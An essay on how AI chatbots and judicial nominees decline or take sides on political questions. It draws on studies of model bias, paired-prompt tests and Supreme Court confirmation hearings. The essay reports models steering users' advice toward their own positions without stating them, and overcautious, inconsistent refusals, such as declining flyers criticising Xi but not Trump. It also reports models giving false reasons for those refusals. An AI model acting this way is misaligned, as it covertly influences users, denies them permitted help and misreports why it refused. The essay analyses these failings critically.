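Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict on policy, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse never stated a view of its own in 282 policy replies, and its own influence was too small to distinguish from zero, so it seems to have kept its positions out of its advice. The advice still may not have been useful, because a vague reply can also score zero on influence.

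Sonnet's own influence on policy was small but distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that it steered users without giving a verdict, because 11% of its replies gave one. If all of those replies had fully supported its own side, they could have raised the average by up to 0.44, more than the 0.31 the researchers measured.

Individual replies are better evidence that a model can steer without declaring a side. Asked whether a small team should keep its code in one repository (a shared store for code) or several, Sonnet had picked one repository. It told a user who leaned towards several that her view deserved more scrutiny and that the case for it was weaker for small teams. When a user leaned towards one, Sonnet offered to test her view too, but then listed that option's strengths. Sonnet never said it disagreed with the first user, but the judges scored the replies at +2.5 and +2.0,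 meaning both favoured a single repository.

Across all topics and models, replies to the hypothetical were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when she leaned against the model's side, and 16% when she leaned towards it. Of the critical replies, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. That figure can mislead because it includes replies that openly disagreed. Grok nearly always gave a verdict but hardly ever called it its own opinion, and a user who reads "No" at the start of a reply knows that Grok disagrees.

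The models promoted their own positions most strongly on moral questions and least on policy questions. They followed the user's leaning less when the decision was her own than when it was hypothetical, but their own influence stayed about the same.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Ministral, Qwen and Muse, which anyone can download and run. A simple classifier used Ministral's activity to predict which side of a policy question the model would pick. It was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies mostly followed the user. The researchers then altered the activity to push each model away from its own side. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical test fell from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also switched sides, though about half came out garbled. A weaker push moved Ministral the same way and left 96% of its replies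 readable. Muse changed much less. In the advocacy test, the strong push made little difference to any of the three. At least in Qwen and Ministral, the positions affected what the models told users, so they were more than a by-product of the forced choice.

The study has several limits. A forced choice shows what a model picks under pressure, which may not amount to a belief. Language models did all the scoring, and there are no human ratings to check the scores against. The researchers used one English wording for each test, studied only first replies and always had the user state a leaning. They also turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to its lowest setting.

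A larger difficulty is that a lean isn't always a fault. The researchers treated all 220 questions as having no correct answer, but one asked what an executive should do when offered a secret look at a competitor's confidential plans. Whichever way the user leaned, Sonnet argued against using the information, as a good adviser would. Its high score on that question doesn't mean it misled anyone.

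The results still matter for reticence on open questions, because an opinion can affect the rest of a reply even when the speaker leaves out the verdict. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that models disclose when their position is shaping their advice, though they accept that disclosure won't remove the influence. A speaker with a good reason to keep her opinion private can follow this recommendation only in part. She can say "I have a view on this, so check whether I've been fair to both sides", and then test the listener's view equally hard whether or not she agrees with it.

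### Can any selection of facts be fair?

A common objection is that nobody can meet the information condition without steering the listener. The speaker has to choose which facts to include, what order to put them in and how to word them, and each choice influences the listener. If so, she might as well state her verdict openly. Some of Weber's colleagues thought it was impossible to keep one's politics out of a lecture. Genetic counsellors have heard the same doubt. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* notes that critics question whether a professional can be nondirective with a less powerful client, and that how information is framed can unintentionally steer a decision.

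Weber accepted part of the objection. He called letting "the facts speak for themselves" the most unfair way to put a political position across to a student. But he argued that teachers still have a duty to try to keep their sympathies out, even if they don't fully succeed. Teachers also make factual mistakes, he said, and they still have a duty to look for the truth.

Even if every selection of facts has some influence, some are much fairer than others. One of the two ways to compare them is by relevance. A fact belongs in the reply if it would noticeably change how an undecided person judges the odds or weighs the gains and losses. Both the payroll records and the job advertisements pass this test, so the official had no good reason to mention only one.

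The other test is whether informed people on each side would accept the selection. Designers of decision aids use a version of it. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) found ten studies that had each asked at least ten users whether an aid was balanced. The share who called it completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. It was at least 70% for all six aids that set out the options side by side, and 48% and 57% for the two that clearly didn't. The aids also differed in other ways.

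Asking the listener has a weakness, because she may not know what is missing. Abhyankar and colleagues point out that people tend to ignore missing information. The woman who heard only about job advertisements might have called the official's reply balanced, but an economist who thinks the wage rise cost jobs would have noticed that the payroll records were missing.

Acceptance by both sides can't be the only test either, since a vague or false reply sometimes pleases both. Someone who thinks the 2020 election was stolen may object to any mention of the audits. His objection should count if he can point to a relevant fact that the reply omits or misstates, but not if he simply dislikes a fact it includes. Weber thought that a devout Catholic and a Freemason would never evaluate the history of religion alike, but that a teacher's knowledge could still be useful to both.

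The two sides may also disagree about what is relevant. Some opponents of abortion think the stage of pregnancy makes no moral difference, while many supporters of abortion rights think it matters a great deal. A speaker can describe the stages and explain why one side considers them important and the other doesn't. Her reply will be longer, and somebody could still criticise her choices. But if she leaves a listener at 63% when the evidence supports 67%, she has done far better than the official who left his listener at 33%.

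## Treating politically opposite requests alike

An open and polite refusal can still be part of an unfair pattern. Suppose a reader asks a librarian for the best book in favour of gun control, and she replies that she doesn't recommend political books, which is a reasonable policy. If she then hands the next reader the best book against gun control, the policy wasn't her real reason for refusing the first.

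*Mirrored requests* are two requests that differ only in political direction. They help show whether declining to take a side is principled, because a rule about the kind of question shouldn't depend on whom the answer helps. The librarian's stated policy covers both readers. Reversing the request changes neither her job nor the difficulty of the question, so if her response changes, she is probably following some other rule.

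Failing this test is stronger evidence of evasion than passing it is of honesty. An official who refuses to say who won the 2020 election, whichever candidate the questioner voted for, is consistent but still withholding a known answer.

It is also easy to write a bad pair. "Argue for banning all abortions" and "argue for allowing abortion in the first three months" are politically opposite, but a chatbot might treat them differently because the first position is more extreme. A chatbot can also respond differently to the same request on different days, just by chance. If it randomly refuses 20% of all requests, it will refuse exactly one request in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). One lopsided pair therefore proves little, and a proper test needs many pairs.

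### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Some requests ask for one-sided work, such as a persuasive essay, a story or a joke. Others ask the model to evaluate the evidence for a position or to say whether it would support a policy.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies on three measures:

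- *Even-handedness.* Both replies should be helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives.* This is the share of replies that acknowledge the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
- *Refusals.* This is the share of requests that the model declines to help with.

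| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Small differences between these scores don't mean much, because Anthropic didn't test all the models under the same conditions. It ran Grok, Llama and its own models with their *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. The models also had different settings for how long to reason before replying.

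The companies have since replaced these models. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With scores this high, the test can still detect a model that becomes much worse, but it does little to distinguish between good models.

The headline score also leaves out the direction of any bias. If a model treats 5 pairs in 100 unevenly, it matters whether all five favour the same party. The figure for opposing perspectives isn't broken down by side either. A model that adds caveats to 40% of its replies might do so equally for both sides, or to 70% of conservative essays and 10% of liberal ones.

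Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, so it checked the results with two other models. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 about 94% of the time and with GPT-5 about 92%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them.

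Anthropic also compared the overall scores that each grader gave the models, using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The two Claude models agreed closely with each other, but graders from the same family may share blind spots. GPT-5's scores are the better check, and they were broadly similar. The grader also showed no obvious sign of favouring its own family, as it gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher marks for even-handedness than either Claude model.

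Anthropic also acknowledges that the test mostly covers American politics, evaluates only the first reply in a conversation and gives every topic the same weight, however much voters care about it.

### Why symmetry is not enough

A chatbot can pass a test of symmetry by being equally unhelpful to both sides. Suppose we send four hypothetical chatbots 100 pairs of mirrored requests, one left-leaning and one right-leaning in each pair, and count how many requests each chatbot answers.

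| Chatbot | Answers both | Answers only the left | Answers only the right | Answers neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Let *b*, *l*, *r* and *n* stand for the four columns of figures, in order. *Symmetry* is the percentage of pairs in which the chatbot treats both requests alike, which is *b* + *n*. *Engagement* is the percentage of all 200 requests that the chatbot answers, which is *b* + (*l* + *r*)/2. The chatbot's *lean* is *l* − *r*.

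| Chatbot | Symmetry | Engagement | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 20 points to the left |
| C | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| D | 100% | 95% | 0 |

Chatbot A refuses every request, so it is perfectly symmetric but useless. B helps most people but favours the left. D is the best of the four, but we need to measure both symmetry and engagement to see that, because A is as symmetric as D and C engages almost as much.

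C shows why it is important to compare the two halves of each pair. Its totals look neutral because it answers 90 requests from each side, but it might be helping only supporters of gun control on one topic and only opponents of abortion on another. The opponents of gun control and supporters of abortion rights it refuses would each have a fair complaint, and refusing one group doesn't make up for refusing the other.

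Counting refusals isn't a good enough measure of engagement either. A chatbot that answered all 200 requests with "this is a complex issue" would refuse nothing and treat everyone alike. It should still fail to meet Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, which requires both replies to be helpful, but only if the grader applies that definition strictly.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed pairs of replies that treated politically opposite requests unequally. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, its even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's on Llama 4's replies. Anthropic's staff read the replies and found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, for example by saying only that the issue was complex and that people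 had different perspectives. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both replies were helpful but one was clearer or argued its case much better. Claude failed pairs of both kinds.

Claude was right to fail the vague replies. If one user asks for an essay supporting a carbon tax and gets it, while another asks for an essay opposing the tax and is told that opinions vary, the second user has received a reply that looks like an answer but doesn't provide what they asked for.

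### When equal answers are wrong

Demanding equal answers to opposite requests is a mistake when the evidence favours one side. "Explain how Biden won in 2020" and "explain how Trump won in 2020" differ only in the name, but Biden won. A chatbot that wrote two equally confident explanations would treat both users alike but misinform the one who asked about Trump.

A chatbot should apply the same standard of evidence to both sides and accept that the answers will sometimes differ. A better comparison would pair the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election with an equally unsupported claim from the other side, such as that hackers changed the vote totals to elect Trump in 2016. A chatbot should reject both. If it rejects one and says of the other that many people have concerns, it is favouring a side.

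Counting corrections can be just as misleading. Suppose ten false claims about voting are circulating, seven of them popular with one party and three with the other. A chatbot that corrects all ten will correct one party more than twice as often, but it applies the same rule to everybody. If it tried to look balanced by correcting three from each party, it would leave four false claims uncorrected.

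A weakness of Anthropic's test is that the grader looks for similar strength of evidence in both replies, even when the requests ask what research supports each position and one has more research behind it. An honest model would give less evidence for the weaker side and might lose points for it. Anthropic also wants its models to be accurate, so it presumably wouldn't want them to invent studies to make the replies match. A score of 100% may therefore not be ideal on a test that includes such requests.

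### Answers to neutral questions

A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides may still favour one of them when a user asks a question. The *Washington Post* tested this in June 2026 by asking six chatbots political questions and checking whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

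| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The right-wing social media platform Gab advertises its AI, Arya, as having conservative principles, yet Arya gave purely left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as purely right-leaning ones. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers. Gemini did so in 93% and never gave a purely right-leaning answer.

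The result for Claude need not contradict the 95% that Opus 4.7 scored on Anthropic's test two months earlier, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's mostly measures whether a model will do the same quality of work for either side when a user asks for it. The *Post* recorded which side a model took when the user hadn't chosen one. Pradhan and colleagues found a similar difference between arguing an assigned side and giving advice.

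How worrying the *Post*'s figures are depends on the questions. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so adding a conservative argument would make a fact or a basic right look like a matter of opinion. This is a good reason not to treat 80% as a measure of bias. But the objection doesn't apply to GPT-5.5's support for higher taxes on the wealthy and government-funded healthcare for everyone, or to its argument against the death penalty, because informed people disagree about all three.

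Gemini's balance wasn't always an advantage either. When asked whether the United States should use its army to conquer new territory, it was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. A history student might find this useful, since governments have used the argument. But presenting it alongside the case against wars of conquest, without explaining how weak it is, would create false balance.

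Grok leaned left on many topics but, unusually, took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched the public position of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. According to The Decoder, this suggests that somebody deliberately changed the model's answers on that topic. The match isn't proof, but users have good reason to ask why a model departs from its usual pattern on a subject its owner cares about.

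### Declining on some issues and taking sides on others

Consistency also matters across topics. Someone who says "I don't take sides on divisive political issues" should follow that rule on all such issues, or explain the exceptions.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) studied how language models choose between two positions on 107 subjects debated in the United States, ranging from abortion to whether golf is a sport. They took the subjects from a website run by *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In each prompt, they described the two positions neutrally and told the model to pick one. They used six versions of the prompt, varying the wording and the order of the positions, and ran each version 15 times, for 90 replies per subject.

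Most models nearly always picked a side. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, was the exception and refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues.

| Issue | How often Claude Opus 4 refused |
|---|---|
| Gun control | 83.3% |
| American socialism | 76.7% |
| Reparations for slavery | 74.4% |
| Sanctuary cities (which limit cooperation with immigration officers) | 68.9% |
| Legal abortion | 37.8% |

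On other divisive issues, Opus 4 hardly ever refused. Like the other four models that the researchers tested on the full list, it supported medical aid in dying and voting rights for people with felony convictions more than nine times in ten, and it usually opposed the death penalty. It is hard to think of a rule for refusing certain kinds of questions that would cover gun control but not the death penalty, because both are mixed questions that divide the parties and on which informed people disagree.

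One possible explanation is that the model had learned a list of sensitive topics. Anthropic had trained its models not to take sides on several named subjects, including abortion and gun control. Such a list can be a sensible precaution, but a user who sees the model decline to take a side on gun control but take one on the death penalty can't tell that a list is the reason.

The refusals also varied from one attempt to the next. On gun control, Opus 4 refused in 75 of its 90 replies and supported gun control in 13 of the other 15. Fifteen replies are too few to measure a lean precisely, but they show that a model that refuses only most of the time may take the same side nearly every time it answers.

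The refusals almost entirely stopped when Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, even when they added equal numbers for each side. The prompt still asked which position the model supported, rather than which side's arguments were better, a question it could have answered without giving its own opinion. If it is wrong for a chatbot to take sides on gun control, it is still wrong after a user pastes in a short essay for each side.

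The prompts were artificial, since few users tell a chatbot to answer "A" or "B". But that explicit instruction makes the refusals more striking, because Opus 4 had to disobey it to refuse.

### Criticising some leaders but not others

The clearest case of unequal refusals concerns national leaders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board independently reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the Board through a trust and made one of the tested models.

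The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). They asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each government, its main institutions and its leaders, and repeated every request five times. They sent all the requests in English from an address in Australia, where this kind of criticism is legal.

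The models refused 14% of these requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the more restrictive ones. The table shows, for three of the models, how many of five flyers each one wrote about each leader. The Board calls the first model Claude Sonnet 4, but it tested Sonnet 4.5.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
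| King Charles III (UK) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Five attempts per leader is a small number, but chance is a poor explanation for the most extreme differences. Sonnet wrote all five flyers about Trump and none of the five about Xi. If the five refusals had been distributed at random among those ten requests, all five would have been for Xi flyers only once in 252 times.

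Some of the refusals also gave false reasons. When Sonnet declined to criticise Erdogan, it said that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", although it criticised Trump and King Charles every time. Gemini declined to criticise Xi, saying that it didn't produce protest flyers or attack world leaders, but it wrote all five flyers about Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so we can't tell from these replies why the models refused. The replies still mislead users, because someone who reads that a chatbot never criticises leaders will assume that it would also refuse to criticise her own president.

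The models could have given a better reason, the user's safety. In the flyer request, the user said there was a protest in the country concerned, and handing out a flyer against the king in Thailand can lead to prison. Some refusals did mention this danger or the law, and nearly all the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks. A speaker can state a concern for safety openly and apply it to every country. But it supports a warning more than a refusal, since an adult can decide for herself whether to take the risk, and a protester in Brisbane may face no such risk.

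Local law doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Sonnet refused four of the five flyers about its president. Turkey punishes people for insulting its president, but Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer about him. Grok 4 Fast wrote all the flyers and limericks for every country, so a developer can build a model that treats these requests alike.

Sonnet 4.5 had scored 94% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, which mostly compared left and right in American politics. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike while treating Trump and Xi differently, so mirrored requests can reveal only the kinds of bias that the test's designers thought to include. The conditions also weren't identical, because Anthropic used its own system prompt and the Board used a short generic one.

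The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether each government was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The models refused 41% of these questions for each group of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. This may be fair, because governments differ in how they treat people, and rating all ten equally would ignore the evidence. The answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, are harder to defend. They were favourable to China 84% of the time and to Turkey 2% of the time.

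*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusals from "soft censorship", in which a model answers but leaves out or plays down important points. A count of refusals would miss soft censorship.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it said that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' answers, and thought the cause was government-influenced text in the training data. Each reply is defensible on its own, but a user who reads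 only Chinese couldn't tell that English speakers get a plainer answer.

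## Judicial nominees who decline to answer

American judges worked out rules for declining political questions long before AI developers had to. The president nominates federal judges, most of whom serve for life, and the Senate votes on whether to confirm them. Before the vote, senators on the Judiciary Committee question each nominee in public. They want to know how the nominee would rule on issues like abortion or gun control, which nominees usually decline to say.

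### The Ginsburg rule

Ruth Bader Ginsburg gave the best-known defence of declining to answer at her 1993 Supreme Court confirmation hearing. She said that a judge sworn to decide impartially "can offer no forecasts, no hints" about her votes. Later in the hearing she called this her rule of "no hints, no forecasts, no previews", and people now call it the *Ginsburg rule*.

She reasoned that judges decide particular cases rather than abstract issues. Each case has its own facts, and lawyers on each side argue about how the law applies to them. A nominee who announces her vote at a hearing has made up her mind before learning those facts or hearing those arguments. Suppose a nominee promises senators that she will strike down any law requiring a 24-hour wait before an abortion. If a state later defends such a law before her, its lawyers can win her vote only if she breaks her promise.

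The Congressional Research Service's *Questioning Judicial Nominees* (2018) describes two more reasons. One is that senators could demand promises in return for their votes, which would give them power over courts that are supposed to be independent. The other is that federal law requires a judge to withdraw from a case if people could reasonably question her impartiality. In 2003 Justice Antonin Scalia gave a speech criticising the idea that the Constitution forbids the words "under God" in the Pledge of Allegiance. He did not take part when the Supreme Court heard a case on that question. Nobody can fill in for a missing justice, so the other eight may split evenly and set no precedent.

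A nominee's general remarks are less likely to suggest that they have prejudged a later case. Descendants of enslaved people once asked a district judge to withdraw from their lawsuit because of what he had told the Senate about judicial restraint some twenty years earlier. He refused, saying his comments were too general to make anyone think he had already decided their case.

Ginsburg declined openly and gave a reason that would apply whichever side her answer pleased. But she didn't apply her rule to everything. She declined to say how she would have voted in *Rust v. Sullivan*, a past case about a government policy that she thought might return, and compared herself to a skier at the top of a slope who would have to keep going once she started. Yet Maine Public reported that she readily discussed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision. John Roberts later said this was because she had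 written a lot about *Roe* and considered her own writings fair game.

Scalia had been much less willing to answer at his own hearing in 1986. He wouldn't even say whether he agreed with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established the courts' power to review laws. If his answer was obvious, he argued, senators didn't need it, and if it wasn't, giving it would prejudice people who came before him later. But senators do need to hear the answer if they have reason to doubt that the nominee accepts the obvious one.

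### Announcing a view and promising a result

Nominees often say that judicial ethics forbid them to answer. The American Bar Association's model code does forbid judicial candidates to make "pledges, promises, or commitments" about likely cases that are inconsistent with deciding them impartially. This applies to promises to the Senate as well as to voters. But the code's commentary allows candidates to announce their personal views if they acknowledge their duty to follow the law regardless. A nominee could therefore say "I think the court decided that case wrongly", but not "I will vote to overturn it".

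The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002). Minnesota elects its judges and had barred candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal or political issues. Gregory Wersal, who was running for the state's supreme court, had handed out leaflets criticising its decisions on crime, welfare and abortion. He challenged the ban and won by five votes to four. The Court did not rule on Minnesota's separate ban on promising results, which was not at issue.

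Minnesota had argued that the ban kept judges impartial. In the majority opinion, Scalia replied that "impartial" has several meanings. If it means treating both parties in a case alike, the ban did little to help, because it restricted talk about issues rather than about parties. If it means having no opinions about the law, a state shouldn't want that, since a lawyer who reached the bench without any would hardly be qualified. If it means being willing to change one's mind, the ban was a poor way to protect that, because candidates could state their views freely until the day they entered the race, and judges state theirs in every opinion they write.

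Ginsburg dissented. She thought that without the ban, candidates could easily get round the rule against promises. A candidate who tells voters "I think this law is unconstitutional" hasn't promised to strike it down, but she knows they will conclude that she would. In Grice's terms, the promise would be an implicature. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted with the majority, later had doubts about her vote, according to SCOTUSblog.

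*White* protects candidates who want to speak. It doesn't oblige a nominee to answer senators, but it weakens the claim that ethics rules forbid her to. Sitting judges have less freedom than other nominees because, under a separate code, they should not comment on the merits of a case that is "pending or impending". Some nominees think this covers almost any legal question, since almost any could reach a court one day. At least one scholar thinks it covers only disputes between identifiable parties who are about to go to court. Where the rules are this unclear, a nominee who says she prefers not to answer is often more accurate than one who says she isn't allowed to.

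### Kagan's criticism

Elena Kagan advised the Judiciary Committee's chairman, Joe Biden, on Ginsburg's nomination. In a 1995 article she called Supreme Court hearings "a vapid and hollow charade", as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Kagan's words may return to haunt her* (2010). She thought senators should insist on learning what kind of justice a nominee would be, including how the nominee was likely to vote.

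In *No Forecasts, No Hints*, Confirmation Tales describes the "pincer movement" that Kagan accused Ginsburg of using. When senators asked about a specific issue, Ginsburg said an answer might forecast her vote, and when they asked something more general, she said judges deal only in specifics. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they rule out nearly every useful question. Kagan proposed that nominees avoid commitments but state their current views on disputed legal questions, which is close to the distinction later made in *White*.

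As a nominee herself in 2010, Kagan said it would be inappropriate "to grade recent decisions of the Supreme Court". The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated her change of position a "Full Flop". She told senators that her article had gone too far in favour of answering. She may have meant it, but she had an obvious interest in saying so, and her change of mind doesn't show that the article was wrong.

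A weakness of Kagan's article is that senators want a nominee's opinion of *Roe* mainly to predict her vote, so a more informative answer is also closer to a promise. Kagan admitted that the line between an opinion and a promise would not always be clear, but she thought nominees could say a great deal before they came near it.

*The Refusal of Supreme Court Nominees to Discuss Legal, Political, and Social Issues* argues that nominees' ethical justifications for declining to answer have no sound legal basis, and that they really want to avoid the fate of Robert Bork, who discussed his legal views at length in 1987 and was rejected by the Senate, 58 votes to 42. A nominee who cares only about being confirmed, but tells senators that ethics prevent her from answering, is being evasive because she is hiding her real reason. But nominees were declining questions thirty years before Bork's hearing,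 so fear of his fate can't explain the whole practice. A nominee can also sincerely believe that ethics prevent her from answering, even if declining helps her get confirmed.

### How often nominees answer

*No Hints, No Forecasts, No Previews* (Farganis and Wedeking, 2011) tested the common belief that nominees became much more evasive after Bork. It covered all 10,883 exchanges between senators and the 30 Supreme Court nominees who had hearings from 1955 to 2010. Two coders classified each reply as fully forthcoming, qualified, not forthcoming, interrupted or a non-answer. In the largest check of their work, they gave the same classification 94% of the time, compared with the 65% expected by chance.

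Nominees sometimes give a reply that looks like an answer but isn't one. In 1981 a senator asked O'Connor whether it was inconsistent to let a girl's parents, but not the father of the child, consent to her abortion. O'Connor described a Utah law on notifying parents, but did not say whether she thought it was inconsistent to treat the parents and the father differently.

Most nominees answered 60–70% of questions fully. The figure fell by about 20 percentage points between Bork and Kagan, but similar declines had happened before. Part of the recent fall probably came from senators asking more about nominees' opinions and less about facts. Replies changed most on civil rights and liberties, where Anthony Kennedy fully answered 85% of questions in 1987 and Sonia Sotomayor fully answered 40% in 2009. Over the same period, nominees fully answered about 80% of questions on how judges should make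 decisions.

Nominees were about as forthcoming with senators from the president's party as with those from the other party. This is some evidence that they were following a rule and not just avoiding hostile questioners, although the two groups of senators may have asked different questions.

When nominees didn't answer fully, they most often said that they didn't know or remember enough. From the early 1980s, they increasingly said that the issue might come before the Court. Farganis and Wedeking suspect that this shift made later nominees seem more evasive than their predecessors, because they were declining more openly.

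In these figures, a question about where a nominee went to law school counts as much as one about abortion, so she could score 70% while avoiding everything senators most wanted to know. The study measured how fully nominees answered, and Farganis and Wedeking make clear that this doesn't show whether the answers were honest.

In *Neil Gorsuch and the Ginsburg Rules*, Ringhand and Collins (2018) used records of every public hearing from 1939 to 2017 to compare Ginsburg with Gorsuch, who repeatedly cited her. According to KCUR (2018), they counted *privileged* replies, in which the nominee declined because the issue might come before the Court or for a similar ethical reason, and *firm* replies, in which the nominee clearly answered the question. Ringhand and Collins combined the two into a single measure of responsiveness.

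Ginsburg gave many privileged replies, or open refusals to answer, but she gave firm answers even more often and was among the five most responsive nominees in the study. Gorsuch gave fewer privileged replies, but so few firm answers that he was the least responsive nominee since 1968. Counting only open refusals would have made him look more forthcoming than Ginsburg.

| Nominee | Declines openly | Gives a firm answer | Replies vaguely |
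|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 100 questions | 65 | 10 |
| B | 10 of 100 questions | 35 | 55 |

Ringhand and Collins conclude that Ginsburg in fact followed two rules. Nominees may decline to discuss issues that are still in dispute, but they should confirm that they accept decisions the country now treats as settled. The second rule matters because a justice who privately rejected such a decision could help overturn it.

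Nominees' answers about *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racially segregated schools, show how a case can move from one rule to the other. Nominees in 1955 and 1959 avoided giving an opinion on it while some senators were still attacking it. In 1971 William Rehnquist called it established constitutional law, and later nominees endorsed it more readily.

Ringhand and Collins count Gorsuch's reply about *Brown* as a refusal to affirm even this case, but he told a senator that *Brown* had corrected "a badly erroneous decision", which sounds a lot like agreement. His other replies fit their description better. When asked about seven more decisions, including *Roe* and *Gideon v. Wainwright*, which guarantees a lawyer to poor defendants, he said only that each was a precedent. *Gideon* is far less controversial than *Roe*, but a listener couldn't have learned that from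 his replies.

### Barrett on climate change

In October 2020 Senator Kamala Harris asked Amy Coney Barrett, then a Supreme Court nominee, whether COVID-19 was infectious and whether smoking caused cancer. Barrett said yes to both. Harris then asked whether climate change was happening and threatening the air and water. Barrett refused to answer, calling the subject "a very contentious matter of public debate", and said a judge should not express views on controversial public policy.

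She declined openly, but her reason applied to questions about policy, and she had been asked about the climate. The Ginsburg rule also doesn't explain why she would answer about smoking but not about the climate, because both subjects have led to major lawsuits. She distinguished them on the grounds that people argue about climate change. This is the behavioural test, which treats any fact as an open question if enough people deny it.

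The Supreme Court hears climate cases, and Barrett could have cited them as a reason not to answer, but they seldom depend on whether people are warming the planet. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the government didn't dispute that human emissions contribute to warming. The justices disagreed about whether the states could sue and what the law required the agency to do. Barrett could have declined to give her opinion on questions like those and still stated the science.

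She had also given other senators different explanations, saying that she was not a scientist, that she had no firm views and that her views were irrelevant to the job. A person can truthfully say they have no firm view, but it is hard to see why a lack of scientific training would stop her from answering a question about the climate but not one about cancer.

### "Certified" as the winner

Nominees have since stretched the rule further. In June 2026, Daniel Traynor, a district judge whom Trump had nominated to an appeals court, refused to say who won the 2020 election, according to Raw Story's *Senator eviscerates Trump judge nominee in clash during hearing* (2026). At two hearings in November, eleven more nominees avoided saying that Biden won.

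At the first hearing, Todd Butler said that "Joe Biden was certified the winner under our system". He wouldn't say who had won the popular vote or the Electoral College, as McNeil reported in *Judicial nominees won't say Biden won in 2020* (2026). When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether Trump had won, Butler replied that Trump "was not certified the winner". The other three nominees also said only that Biden was certified.

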